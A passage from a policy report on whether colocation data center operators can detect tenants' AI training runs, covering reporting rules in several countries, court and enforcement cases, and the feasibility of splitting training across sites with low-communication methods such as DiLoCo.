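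Under this reading, the rule would have applied to CoreWeave, which rents out the computers at Denton, and not to Core Scientific. That would make sense, since CoreWeave knows its customers and can monitor its machines. But the proposal covered only foreign customers, so CoreWeave would not have had to report training runs by OpenAI, the American company that likely uses the Denton chips.

The department had not finalized the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order on AI that called for the reports on foreign training runs. The duty to identify customers also rested on a January 2021 order, which the revocation left in place.

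#### India and the purpose of hire

India's rules reach further into the colocation business. In April 2022 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), a government agency, directed data centers, cloud providers and some other companies to keep records about their customers. The records include verified names and addresses, dates of hire, internet addresses, who owns the customer and why it hired the service. Companies must keep them for at least five years after the customer leaves. The directions list data centers separately from cloud providers and do not exempt those that only house customers' machines.

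The purpose of hire might show whether a tenant plans to train AI. If a tenant in India told its operator that it planned to install equipment for large-scale AI training, as Hut 8's tenant in Texas did, the operator would have a clear reason to record it. But a tenant could state its purpose as "hosting" or "computing services", which would be true but uninformative. The operator would have no way to check either answer.

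The directions also apply to cloud providers, so if CERT-In asked a colocation operator for a tenant's record and found that the tenant was a cloud company, it could then ask that company about its own customers. In principle, it could also compare records from several operators and find the same customer or owner at different sites. The companies keep these records and do not file them regularly, so CERT-In would first need a reason to ask for them.

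#### Licensed data centers in China

China licenses data centers as a telecommunications business. The official description of that business includes housing and maintaining customers' servers, so colocation operators need a license. Market-entry rules from 2012 require license holders to run systems that manage customer and internet-address records, keep access logs and help find illegal content.

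These systems make Chinese operators responsible for some of the network monitoring that Equinix leaves to its customers. But they are designed mainly for websites and other public services, and would be less useful for recognizing training. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to exchange little data with the public internet while it is under way. An inference service has to receive requests and send answers, so an access log might help distinguish the two. Accelerators with little public traffic are more likely to be training, although they could also be processing a company's private archive.

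### Rules on AI hardware

Export controls concern chips and the companies that receive them. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department published guidance to help exporters recognize buyers who might pass advanced AI chips on to prohibited users. One warning sign is a data center that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling and space to run the chips. In a colocation building, the operator is the obvious party to confirm this. An exporter who follows the guidance may therefore alert the operator to a shipment before it arrives, and may discover that the stated destination could not have run the chips.

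The guidance does not require operators to file regular reports. It deals with diversion, so it does not matter whether a legitimate buyer trains models or runs inference. The department also warned, in a separate statement issued at the same time, that companies may need a license if they know that someone will use advanced chips to train models for certain military or weapons purposes on behalf of a party based in China or another restricted country. An operator that provides only space and power might fall outside many of these rules, but it would have good reason to get legal advice if a tenant told it about such a project.

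In US export law, to "know" something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts. An operator covered by the rules therefore cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious warning signs. This does not create a general duty to inspect cages, because an operator with no sign of a violation is not deliberately avoiding the facts by leaving them uninspected. A rack of busy accelerators does not count as a sign of a violation.

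#### The cluster reporting duty

Executive Order 14110 required that large computing clusters be reported to the US government. It covered clusters with a theoretical capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations per second and network connections of more than 100 gigabits per second between machines. About 50,000 H100s running at 8-bit precision would reach that capacity and draw roughly 50 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the Denton site has five times the threshold capacity.

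*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes this duty as one for cloud providers that host large clusters. But the order itself applied to companies, individuals and other organizations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a potential large-scale cluster, and required them to report its existence, location and total computing power.

In ordinary colocation those words fit the tenant best. At Denton, CoreWeave acquired the chips and has possession of them, while Core Scientific supplied the building. One could argue that an operator also possesses a cluster in its locked building, but then both companies would have had to report the same machines, and the operator might not have known their computing power. An operator that assembled a cluster for its customer as a managed service would have had more reason to think it had to report, since it arguably helped develop the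 cluster.

The government would have learned from a report where the largest clusters were, but not what they were running. The order separately required developers of very large models to report their runs. The cluster threshold applied to machines in a single data center, so a developer could have split a run among smaller sites that each fell below it. The developer would still have had to report the run if its total computation was large enough.

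Ansari argues that the order, though since revoked, showed that governments can administer such reporting and cloud providers can comply. The European returns suggest that colocation operators may find it harder. A cloud provider or other chip owner can report a cluster from its own records, but a colocation operator would have to ask its tenant, and European tenants have already refused to answer similar questions. Placing a revived duty on the owner of the chips would avoid that problem.

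### What cloud providers know by comparison

Heim and colleagues list the customer data that cloud providers hold and rate how useful each type would be for oversight. They drew on the privacy policies of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave, and on interviews with six commercial providers. Their list can be compared with what colocation operators know about their tenants.

| Type of record | Cloud provider | Colocation operator |
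|---|---|---|
| Customer details, such as name, payment data and internet addresses used to log in | Collects them | Knows the tenant, but usually lacks its remote logins and its own customers |
| Billing data, such as the hardware requested and hours of use | Collects them | Knows the reserved power and sometimes the chip model, but lacks hours of use for each machine |
| Cluster data, such as power use and traffic between machines | Collects them | Can meter power, but lacks traffic inside the cage |
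| Machine data, such as processor and memory activity | Some providers collect them | Lacks them |
| Job data, such as code, training data and settings | Does not normally collect them | Lacks them |

Neither kind of company normally sees the job data, so in practice they differ in what billing, cluster and machine data they have. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers could use these records to estimate how much computation a customer has used and to recognize large training runs. For the estimate, which they call compute accounting, the provider multiplies the capacity of the rented chips by the time the customer had them. This gives an upper limit on the computation any single job could have used.

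A colocation operator can calculate such a limit only roughly, because it usually sells power instead of chip time. Suppose a customer trains a model on 1,000 H100s for 30 days. A cloud bill would show 720,000 H100-hours, which is about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the 8-bit precision and 40% efficiency assumed earlier. At one kilowatt per chip, a colocation bill would show 720,000 kWh. That total does not identify the chips, so the operator cannot convert it into FLOP with the same confidence.

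Heim and colleagues suggest that, to recognize training, providers look at the number of chips, how steadily the chips work and how they exchange data. They cite research in which software used data from individual machines to distinguish AI jobs across ten types of model with 95% accuracy. They also warn that laboratory tests may not represent large commercial systems, and that even a 5% error rate could be too high if each alarm triggered a report to a regulator. The power experiments also had a false-alarm problem, which better access to the machines reduces but does not eliminate.

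Under their suggested procedure, the provider verifies the customer's identity, asks the customer to declare what the hardware is for, runs automated checks on the jobs and investigates when the results are unclear. A colocation operator could ask for the same declaration, and India's directions already require something similar. The operator could compare the declaration with the tenant's power use and perhaps its chip model, but could not run the automated checks on the machines without the tenant's permission.

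Cloud providers also have a limited view of split runs. Ansari points out that each provider's records cover only its own service, not computers that customers run themselves. Heim and colleagues therefore call for common standards that would let regulators combine reports from several providers. Colocation operators would need the same arrangement but would contribute much less, since most of their records concern power and floor space. Chip owners have better records, and several of the rules below already apply to them or their customers.

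| Rule and status | Does it cover ordinary colocation? | What must someone report or record? | Would this reveal the workload? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, in force | Yes, from 500 kilowatts per site | Annual energy, server capacity and traffic for the whole site | No, though it may indicate a large installation |
| EU rating scheme, published in September 2026, with first labels expected in 2027 | Yes, above 500 kilowatts per site | Mainly data about the building for a public label | No |
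| US proposal on infrastructure as a service (2024), not final by January 2025 | Probably not, but it covers tenants that rent out servers | Foreign customers' identities and their training of highly capable models | Yes, for some foreign customers of those tenants |
| India's CERT-In directions (2022) | Yes | Customer's identity, ownership and purpose of hire | Only if the stated purpose is specific and true |
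| China's licensing rules for data centers | Yes | Customer and internet-address records, and access logs | Rarely, through the amount of public traffic |
| US guidance on diversion of AI chips (May 2025) | Indirectly, when an exporter asks the operator | Whether the site can power, cool and house the chips | No, though it may reveal a planned delivery |
| Cluster duty in Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | Probably only the tenant | Existence, location and total computing power of the cluster | No, only the computing capacity |

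## Cases in which operators did or did not know what tenants ran

Few rules require operators to report what their tenants compute, so cases that ended in a raid, lawsuit or scandal help show what operators learn in practice. In five such cases between 2009 and 2026, outsiders raised the alarm: unpaid suppliers, the police, copyright owners, export officials and journalists. Most of the cases concern fraud, piracy or smuggled chips, so they are better evidence of how operators learn of problems than of how they would treat an AI training run.

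### The Dallas raids of 2009

In spring 2009 the FBI raided two Dallas colocation companies that housed other businesses' servers in space they rented in larger buildings. *FBI Defends Disruptive Raids on Texas Data Centers* (Zetter, 2009) reported that agents removed about 220 servers from Crydon Technology on March 12. On April 2 they seized the equipment at Core IP Networks, which housed about 50 businesses, according to *FBI Seizes Servers at Dallas Data Center* (Miller, 2009).

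The investigation began when AT&T and Verizon complained about unpaid bills. According to an FBI affidavit described by Data Center Knowledge, they alleged that companies housed in Crydon's space had defrauded them of millions of minutes of internet telephone traffic. Core IP's chief executive, Matthew Simpson, said at the time that neither he nor his company had done anything illegal. He said the FBI was investigating a former customer that no longer had equipment with Core IP.

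A jury did not believe Simpson and in December 2011 convicted him of conspiracy to commit fraud, a spam offense, destroying evidence and registering a false domain name, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants Convicted in Massive Cybercrime Conspiracy* (2011). Crydon's owner, Michael Faulkner, had pleaded guilty. An appeals court later reversed Simpson's domain name conviction and sent his 40-year sentence back for review, but upheld the other convictions. Simpson knew what was going on because he took part in it. The court's opinion, by Graves (2014), in *United States of America v. Matthew Norman Simpson*, cites testimony that he and Faulkner set up shell companies together and describes evidence that he helped keep complaints about spam from reaching a network provider.

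The building owners could claim ignorance much more credibly. The Justice Department lists the landlords of both raided sites among the victims, along with power companies. The conspirators had given their victims false credit histories and paid people, some of them homeless, to pose as directors of shell companies. An operator can normally tell who its tenant is, but the Dallas fraud was designed to hide this, and unpaid bills eventually exposed the scheme.

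The raids also hit customers whom nobody suspected. One of them, Liquid Motors, asked a federal court to order the return of its servers. The court refused after the agent in charge explained that others might have used the equipment for fraud, according to Information Security News. Investigators could not immediately tell which of the seized machines were relevant to the case.

### The seizure of DigitalOne's servers in 2011

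DigitalOne, a Swiss web hosting company, leased space for its servers in a data center in Reston, Virginia. On June 21, 2011, FBI agents came to seize one DigitalOne customer's servers. Schwartz (2011), in *Are You Ready For An FBI Server Takedown?*, connects the raid with scareware, software that frightens people into paying for fake protection. The Next Web's *The F.B.I. confiscated an Instapaper server in an unrelated raid* (2011) mentions a press report linking the raid to the hacking group Lulz Security.

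DigitalOne had no staff on site. According to The New York Times' *F.B.I. Seizes Web Servers, Knocking Sites Offline* (2011), the data center's operator told DigitalOne about the raid three hours after it started and gave the company an agent's name and telephone number. A public records request by Mocek (2011), *Warrant for FBI seizure of CoreSite servers on 2011-06-21*, names the operator as CoreSite, though a private citizen's request is weak evidence of who ran the building. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the operator had noticed the suspect customer before the agents came.

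DigitalOne's chief executive said the company had supplied the information needed to find the servers at a particular internet address. As the tenant, DigitalOne could match an address to a machine, while the colocation operator controlled physical access to the machines. The agents still took more than they had come for. DigitalOne first complained that it had lost tens of unrelated servers, although the agents should have removed only three. Daring Fireball's *The FBI Confiscated an Instapaper Server in an Unrelated Raid* (2011) reproduces a later email in which the chief executive gave a smaller figure, one enclosure of 16 servers.

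The FBI's seizure of servers from DigitalOne took down the websites of at least 120 companies, and most of DigitalOne's customers were hosting companies with hundreds or thousands of smaller customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites* (2011). The creator of Instapaper, an application for saving articles, leased one of the seized servers for the application. The building's operator had a contract with DigitalOne and probably had little reason to know the names of these other companies.

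### Megaspeed and Bridge Data Centres

The largest AI case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rented out Nvidia chips. Bridge Data Centres, an operator owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, had earmarked 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed in Malaysia, enough for about 68,000 H100s at one kilowatt each. In February 2026 Bridge told its lenders that another cloud company, Zenlayer, had replaced Megaspeed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). By then the US government was investigating who owned Megaspeed and whether it had smuggled chips to China.

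Bridge gave no reason for the change in its letter and declined to comment. The timing suggests that the investigation influenced its decision. Bridge also had a financial motive to avoid trouble, because it was seeking billions of dollars in new loans, and lenders want tenants who will keep paying. Bridge does not seem to have objected to AI training itself. People who described the letter called Zenlayer a specialist in AI training models.

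Officials became suspicious well before Bridge acted. In late 2024, US export inspectors reportedly found Nvidia servers at Megaspeed's Malaysian site still sealed in shipping crates when they should have been running, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. A newspaper investigation drew wider attention to the case in October 2025. Nvidia spot-checked Megaspeed's sites several times that year and saw large numbers of servers at Bridge's buildings in the fall. It has repeatedly said it found no evidence of diversion, Thairath Online reports.

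If the crates were in one of Bridge's buildings, Bridge could have had its own evidence that something was unusual. Equipment drawing 68.4 megawatts at full power uses about 49 million kWh in 30 days, while servers in crates use none. A power meter would show that difference far more clearly than the difference between training and inference. But new tenants often take months to install their machines, so low power use might not have worried anyone at Bridge, at least as long as the rent was paid.

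Megaspeed is suspected of shipping chips on to China and of renting computing time to Chinese users over the internet. A colocation operator is better placed to check the first suspicion, because the equipment would have to leave the building, past cameras and possibly through a removal log. Renting computing time would leave every server in place, and only Megaspeed, as the cloud provider, would have had the customer records.

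In November 2026 Malaysia began investigating whether hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary had left for other countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that restricted Nvidia chips were in a Chinese data center linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. Both claims remain allegations. Bloomberg's reporters traced one server rack to the manufacturer Gigabyte Technology, according to *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026), but that does not establish that the rack was ever in a Bridge building.

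### Reports of AI training in Malaysia

In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centers and take the finished models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports, according to Fortune (2025). A data center's entry records might show such a visit, but they would not show what the drives contained or what the visitors did with the data. If a cloud company owned the servers, it could have found this out more easily than the building's operator.

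An operator that found out what a tenant ran might not have had a local rule to enforce. The Malaysian government confirmed that Nvidia-powered AI servers are not restricted items under Malaysian law, according to TechNave's *Malaysia investigates Nvidia-powered AI Servers used by China*. It still expects companies to follow other countries' export rules that apply to them, because they could otherwise face sanctions.

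The press has also identified companies that use chips through an intermediary. In March 2026, w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was working on a deployment of that size with Aolani Cloud, which would acquire the chips. Aolani said it was then operating about $100 million worth of hardware, so most of the reported deployment was presumably still to come. As at Denton, a landlord could learn the end user's name from a newspaper even if its contract named only the cloud company.

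Governments can have trouble finding out where servers are, let alone what they run. Fortune (2025) reported in March 2025 that Singaporean authorities were investigating possible fraud in the sale of servers that might contain Nvidia chips. They did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia or gone elsewhere, and asked Malaysia and the United States for help. If the servers had been in a colocation hall, its operator could probably have confirmed that from its delivery records or by looking in the cage, but the investigators would first have needed to know which operator to ask.

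### What the courts expected Steadfast to know

The copyright case *ALS Scan v. Steadfast Networks* tested how much an infrastructure provider must know about its customers' users. Steadfast, which also sells colocation, had leased servers to Flixya for ten years, according to TorrentFreak's *Hosting Provider Steadfast Maintains DMCA Safe Harbor Defense For Trial*. Flixya used them to run Imagebam, an image-sharing site. Steadfast apparently owned the servers, while Flixya controlled the website. A colocation operator has less control than Steadfast did because the tenant also owns the hardware.

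ALS Scan, a publisher of adult photographs, complained that Imagebam's users were posting its pictures without permission. Steadfast received hundreds of notices and said it had forwarded all of them to its customer. It argued that it could not remove individual pictures and that shutting down the whole site, its only other option, would have been disproportionate.

In *ALS Scan, Inc. v. Cloudflare, Inc., et al* (2017), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed an early version of the claims against Steadfast because ALS Scan had alleged little more than that Steadfast "hosts" pirate sites. The judge admitted not knowing whether the word had a settled meaning in the industry, and distinguished an earlier case, brought by Louis Vuitton, in which the losing defendants had directly controlled the servers and routed traffic to the offending websites.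 Another defendant in the Louis Vuitton case, Managed Solutions Group, had leased them servers, bandwidth and some internet addresses but did not run the servers, and won its part of the case. Managed Solutions Group's position is closer to a colocation operator's than the losing defendants' was.

ALS Scan revised its complaint but lost again in 2018, and in July 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the result by two votes to one. The majority found that Steadfast could not supervise, access, locate or delete Imagebam accounts, and could not tell from a web link where a picture was stored. TorrentFreak's *Hosting Provider is Not Liable for ‘Pirate’ Site, US Appeals Court Rules* reports that the majority called the number of notices "legally irrelevant". Steadfast knew from past notices that infringement was happening on the site, but not which pictures would infringe next, and Imagebam had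 apparently removed the pictures it was notified about. Judge Clifton dissented, arguing that with so many complaints, a jury could find that Steadfast knew the infringement would continue.

The majority's reasoning applies at least as well to colocation. Goldman, in *Data Center Avoids Copyright Liability By Forwarding DMCA Notices to Its Customer*, points out that data centers typically provide internet access and physical space, and that Steadfast could shut off its customer's service but could not fix individual items in Imagebam's database. A colocation operator would be limited in the same way. But the opinion is unpublished, so later courts do not have to follow it.

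The Supreme Court has since made knowledge less important in such cases. In March 2026 it ruled on a claim against Cox, an internet provider that had received notice of more than 160,000 alleged infringements by its subscribers, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). A provider is now liable for its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, which is shown by its encouraging infringement or tailoring the service to it. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *17.21 Secondary Liability* explains that "mere knowledge" is not enough.

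These cases offer limited reassurance to an operator with a suspicious AI tenant. The Cox ruling concerns copyright, whereas US export law can treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. The cases also depended on outsiders who could see the infringement online and send a notice. A training run normally puts nothing on the public internet while it is under way, so no outsider is in ALS Scan's position to notify the operator.

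### How the cases came to light

| Case | What raised the alarm | What the operator did | Where the accusation stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core IP, 2009 | Telephone companies' complaints about unpaid bills | Its chief executive denied wrongdoing | Jury convicted him, and an appeals court upheld three of four convictions |
| DigitalOne, 2011 | Police inquiry into one of its customers | The building's operator told DigitalOne during the raid | The accounts give no verdict on the customer |
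| Megaspeed, 2024 to 2026 | Export inspection, then journalism | Bridge replaced the tenant without giving a reason | Under investigation in November 2026 |
| Hard drives in Malaysia, 2025 | Journalism | Unknown | Malaysia was verifying the reports in June 2025 |
| Steadfast, 2016 to 2020 | Copyright owner's notices | Forwarded the notices to its customer | Courts rejected the claims against Steadfast |

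None of the inquiries in these accounts began with a power reading or an operator's technician. One explanation is that heavy power use is normal business for a colocation operator. Unauthorized cryptocurrency mining can attract attention in an office or university because the miner doesn't pay for the electricity. A colocation tenant that mines on its own servers usually does pay for its power, so the operator may simply regard it as a good customer. A tenant on a flat fee is an exception, since its extra use costs the operator money.

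Another explanation is that operators do notice problems and deal with them privately. Bridge's letter went to its lenders, and the public heard about it only because people who had seen it spoke to reporters. An operator uneasy about a smaller tenant could decline to renew the contract without telling anyone. The public record therefore probably understates both how often tenants misbehave and how often operators find out.

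### Undiscovered cases and covert split runs

These examples cannot show how often operators miss something, because a case that nobody discovers leaves no record. The number of public cases depends on two unknowns:

public cases = all cases × share that become public.

The five public cases could be the only ones, or they could be 1% of 500. Even a scheme that leaves angry creditors can last for years. Prosecutors dated the start of the Dallas conspiracy to March 2003, six years before the raids.

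The public cases are also unrepresentative, because each involved an alleged victim, a suspected crime or an export rule that someone wanted to enforce. A developer that bought its chips legally, paid its bills and trained a model would give telephone companies, copyright owners and export inspectors no reason to complain, however many buildings it used.

There appears to be no public case of a covert split run in colocation space. The known examples of computing across sites are open. For instance, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that joins GPUs in two data centers 83 kilometers apart, both belonging to the same operator, QTS. The lack of a covert case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one, because no operator in these cases had a duty to look for split runs and none could see into a competitor's building.

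## Whether a training run could be divided among colocation sites

A developer could probably divide a training run among colocation sites, because several groups have openly trained language models on machines in different places linked by ordinary internet connections. The largest of those runs used about a thousandth of the computation used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run in 2025. Evidence about larger divided runs comes mainly from extrapolations of small experiments. A developer would also have to find enough suitable space, which is harder in some kinds of colocation than in others.

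### How distant sites train one model

Low-communication training avoids the very fast connections that an ordinary run needs to exchange results at every step. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run that repeated this cycle:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy without contacting the others. In Covenant-72B it took 30 steps, which lasted 20 minutes.
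3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is its update.
4. The site compresses the update and sends it.
5. The sites average the updates, apply the average to the old parameters and start again with the same new model.

The last step follows the formula

new parameters = old parameters − α × average update,

where α sets how far the model moves in each round. Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50, and two sites train it to 0.46 and 0.48. Their updates are 0.04 and 0.02, with an average of 0.03. If α is 1, as it was for most of Covenant-72B, both sites start the next round at 0.47. DiLoCo, the Google method behind much of this work, also adds momentum, so part of the previous rounds' movement carries over into the next.

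Each site in the Covenant-72B run compressed its updates by sending only the 64 largest changes from each block of 4,096 numbers, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. It stored the rest and added most of it to the next update, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send.

Newer versions also avoid long pauses for the exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) divides the model into 24 pieces and exchanges one at each step while training continues. A central program combines the pieces from whichever sites are ready and sends back the result. A slow or broken site misses that exchange and catches up later.

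### The traffic for a 70-billion-parameter model

At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, an uncompressed update for a model with 70 billion parameters is 140 gigabytes (GB). Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, sending it takes

140 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 1,120 seconds,

or about 19 minutes. Each step of Covenant-72B lasted about 40 seconds. If sites with the same step length sent a full update after every step, they would spend about 97% of their time waiting. With 30 steps between exchanges, they would still wait for almost half of it.

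Compression removes most of the remaining delay. Covenant-72B's compression settings work out to about 0.22 bits per parameter, so the same update shrinks to 1.9 GB and takes 15 seconds to send. Lidin and colleagues report a compression ratio of more than 146, which matches these settings if the uncompressed numbers are 32-bit. For 16-bit numbers, the ratio is about 73.

Each site also has to receive the other sites' updates. In Covenant-72B, each participant downloaded every selected update, so the download grew with the number of participants. The table applies the same arrangement to 20 sites and a 70-billion-parameter model.

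| Transfer | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Send one uncompressed 16-bit update | 140 GB | 19 minutes |
| Send one compressed update | 1.9 GB | 15 seconds |
| Receive 19 compressed updates | 36 GB | 4.9 minutes |

Covenant-72B's exchanges took 70 seconds on average, so its machines spent about 94.5% of the time training. Lidin and colleagues state that each node used no more than 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At that upload speed, sending one update for the 72.7-billion-parameter model would take about 2.4 minutes, roughly twice the reported average for an exchange. The limits may have applied to each accelerator instead of each site, or the compression may have been stronger than described. The 70-second average is therefore weak evidence of how slow a connection a site could use.

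Bandwidth should rarely be the main obstacle in colocation. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, a speed it describes as relatively achievable with existing internet connections between data centers. At 5 gigabits per second, receiving the 19 updates would take about a minute.

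### Divided runs that developers have published

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways to train a model across distant sites. In distributed training, one organization coordinates the whole run. In decentralized training, a community contributes computers without a central organization in charge. A run split among colocation sites is distributed training, whereas most published runs over the internet come closer to decentralized training. Those published runs still help show what a single developer could do, because both kinds use the same technical methods.

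Google researchers introduced the DiLoCo training method in 2023. They found that sites could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s at 14 nodes. The nodes trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then took about eight minutes to synchronize.

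Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, was about eight times as large in total computation. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part at some point. Analysts commonly estimate a language model's training computation as

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. With 72.7 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens, Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. One megawatt of H100s could do that much in about a week under the assumptions used earlier.

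| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Psyche Consilience (2025 checkpoint) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² |

Covenant-72B produced a usable model. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Llama 2 led 84.3% to 80.6%. Meta trained Llama 2 in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as many tokens. The comparison is encouraging for divided training, but the models used different data and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so some of Covenant-72B's performance may come from better data.

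A divided run can use a lot of computation and still produce a weak model. The version of Psyche Consilience that Lidin and colleagues tested had used more than half as much computation as Covenant-72B but scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what random guessing would achieve on a test with four options per question. The result provides little evidence about DiLoCo, because Consilience used a different method to reduce communication and was still being trained.

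Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but was trained on only about a thousandth as many tokens. Cruz's *Orion-100B* explains that the developer, Macrocosmos, stopped the run after about two days because of the cost and regards it as a test of the system. The run was closer than the community projects to one split among several colocation operators, because Macrocosmos used 48 Nvidia A100s from multiple providers in five US data centers and directed them all itself. But it rented the chips, so the providers were more like cloud companies than colocation operators.

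Large companies have divided the training of bigger models among their own sites. NVIDIA trained the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 340B across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart. Kryś and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 also used several data centers, though the distances are not public. These companies can use dedicated fiber, so their results do not show that a run of the same size would work over ordinary internet connections.

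Frontier runs are still far larger than any published run over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* implies that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Frontier runs have probably grown since that 2025 comparison. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that decentralized runs were growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about fivefold. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years.

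Epoch AI considers much larger training runs over the internet technically feasible. It doubts that decentralized training will catch up with the largest centralized runs this decade, mainly because community projects would struggle to gather enough accelerators. That reason would not apply to a wealthy developer that bought its own chips and placed them in colocation sites, because it would not depend on volunteers. But such a developer could usually afford a single large data center, which would train the model more efficiently.

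### What division costs

The first drawback is that the model learns less efficiently. While sites train separately, their copies of the model diverge, and the average of several good updates can be worse than one update based on all the data. Epoch AI estimates from published DiLoCo experiments that training at eight sites instead of one has the same effect as reducing the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times the computation of an undivided one.

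This estimate may be too pessimistic for large models. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters in eight separate groups, and all three performed about as well as conventionally trained models. For one comparison, Douillard reports average test scores of 64.1% for the divided method and 64.4% for the conventional one. The team also found that the divided method compared better as models grew. However, eight groups are far fewer than hundreds of sites, and 9 billion parameters is small for a current model.

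Memory is a firmer limit for a small site. In DiLoCo and the method behind Covenant-72B, every site must hold the whole model and the extra numbers that training requires. A common rule of thumb is that these take 16 bytes per parameter, not counting temporary results. A model with 70 billion parameters would need about 1,100 GB, more than the 640 GB in a server with eight H100s. Each Covenant-72B participant needed eight B200s, which have more memory, and moved some of the data out of the accelerators when it was not in use.

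Another approach is to divide the model itself, so that each machine holds only some of its layers. The machines then have to pass intermediate results to one another for every small batch of data, so communication becomes much more frequent. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes training Pluralis-8B this way for 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Even with the intermediate results compressed about a hundredfold, the run produced only 63% as much training per unit of available computing power as a centralized H100 system.

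Orion-100B also divided the model into parts. According to Cruz, it trained about 65% as fast as the same equipment would have in one place. Training stopped for about 22 minutes after every 100 minutes to combine the copies. Including these pauses, its overall speed would have been about 53% of that of the same equipment in one place, assuming that equipment needed no such pauses. Cruz expects longer periods between exchanges to remove most of the pauses, but Macrocosmos did not test this in the 100-billion-parameter run.

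Equipment failures are a smaller problem for a divided run than one might expect. Meta's Llama 3 run, which used 16,384 H100s, was interrupted about once every 50,000 accelerator-hours. At that rate, a site with 1,000 H100s would have an interruption about every two days. In a synchronous run across 50 such sites, an interruption would occur at one of them about once an hour, and all the others might have to wait.

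Decoupled DiLoCo avoids this by letting the other sites continue. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. When divided into eight separate groups, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could also shrink when machines failed. Their real experiments used only thousands of chips. The Pluralis-8B run used real machines and continued through 607 departures. In separate tests on a smaller model, Avraham and colleagues found that learning suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in combining their copies of the model.

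Maintenance is still harder when the machines are in many buildings. One cluster can have a permanent repair team and a shared stock of spare parts, but a tenant with many small sites has to send staff between them or pay each operator for remote hands. Covenant-72B had more participants than it needed, so it could tolerate unreliable ones. An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, but the run used updates from only 16.9 of them. It rejected some updates because it had to screen strangers, which a developer that owned all the machines would not need to do.

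*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models these costs and concludes that a well-funded developer could exceed existing and proposed regulatory limits on training computation by dividing a run among many small sites. Its main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the AI model being trained. Rahman extrapolates from these to AI models 10 to 300 times as large and to up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP.

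### Whether colocation has the room

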